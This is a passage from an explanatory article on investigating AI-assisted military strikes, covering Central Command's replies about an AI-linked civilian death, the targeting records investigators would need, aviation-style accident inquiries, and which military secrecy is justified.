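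Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), part of a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that the journalists asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first answered that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then added, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

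The second answer concerns one strike, though later accounts often treat it as a general admission about AI strikes in Iraq. It also weakens the first answer. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets, so an investigation of this kind could find "no indication" of AI because the investigators did not check for it.

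Jessica Dorsey said in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the answer implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That is possible, but a log may exist that the spokesperson could not search, or Moore may have been imprecise about which targets the software helped to find. None of these explanations is reassuring two years after a death. The public evidence does not show that AI selected the car.

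### What investigators need

A useful log would preserve the decision as the officer met it. For the clinic, it would need at least this:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The recommendation as displayed | Whether the officer could see the age and source of the label |
| The score and the threshold | How doubtful the label was, and who chose the cut-off |
| The versions of the software and data | Whether the old record caused the label; investigators could run the system again |
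| The time spent, and the nominations waiting | Whether she had time to call the liaison cell |
| Who could have refused, and any objections | Whether someone with authority to stop the strike knew of a doubt |

Storage is a weak reason not to keep these records. Saving a two-megabyte screenshot for each of 1,000 nominations a day would take two gigabytes a day, about the size of a downloaded film. Keeping old versions of the data takes more space but is routine in commercial software. Linking each recommendation to the strike that followed is harder. The geospatial agency that has run much of Maven's image analysis already puts a standard disclosure on intelligence produced with AI, according to Airwars. That disclosure helps an investigator only if it stays with the intelligence all the way into the strike file.

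### Accident inquiries and military inquiries

Civil aviation separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident inquiry is to prevent future accidents. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can take part. Investigators should publish a final report, within a year if possible. The rules restrict the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the inquiry, so that crews will speak openly. Police can run a separate criminal inquiry.

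The rules for investigating air crashes do not guarantee an independent inquiry when a military weapon causes the crash. Iran led the inquiry into flight 752 although its own forces had shot the aircraft down.

Some American military assessments of civilian harm are brief, while an "AR 15-6" investigation, which a commander orders to establish facts, can run to hundreds of pages. The Army's report on the Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait has nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The readable parts contain no recommendations for discipline and little about how to prevent another such attack. An official said that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry, according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry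 Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*.

The Kuwait inquiry, like an aviation inquiry, assigned no blame, but it did not publish the lessons that make that approach worthwhile. The families in the Kuwait case at least received briefings. The findings of the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike reportedly include over-reliance on AI. They had been almost complete for months by October 2026, but officials planned to hold them until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress included provisions to force their release.

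### What secrecy protects

Some of the secrecy is justified. The Army will not publish how the drone in Kuwait evaded its sensors, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Russian state news agency TASS in *US air defenses failed to detect Iranian drone that killed six troops*. Those details could help Iran evade the sensors again. An enemy who learned a classifier's threshold could build decoys to exceed it, and a published intercept might expose an informant or an ally's equipment. Junior witnesses may also need protection from retaliation.

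These reasons do not cover everything that militaries withhold. In 2023 an American airstrike aimed at an al-Qaeda leader in Syria killed a civilian by mistake. Central Command called the strike lawful but said it had revealed "several issues that could be improved", according to KOAA's *US mistakenly killed civilian in airstrike targeting Al-Qaeda leader in Syria*. Central Command did not name the issues, and it classified many other facts. An enemy would gain little from learning that a map was eight years old, that an officer had two minutes to decide, or that nobody compared a target with the no-strike list. The Pentagon published its inquiry into the 1988 Iran Air shootdown, including the crew's errors, within two months.

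Investigators from outside the chain of command, with security clearance and access to the full logs, could publish causes of this kind while keeping sensor ranges and sources secret. As aviation inquiries try to do, they could promise witnesses that their statements would not be used to discipline them. Prosecutors would still have access to the logs. Some officers would escape punishment because their statements were protected, but the army would be more likely to learn about the outdated record before another crew relied on it.
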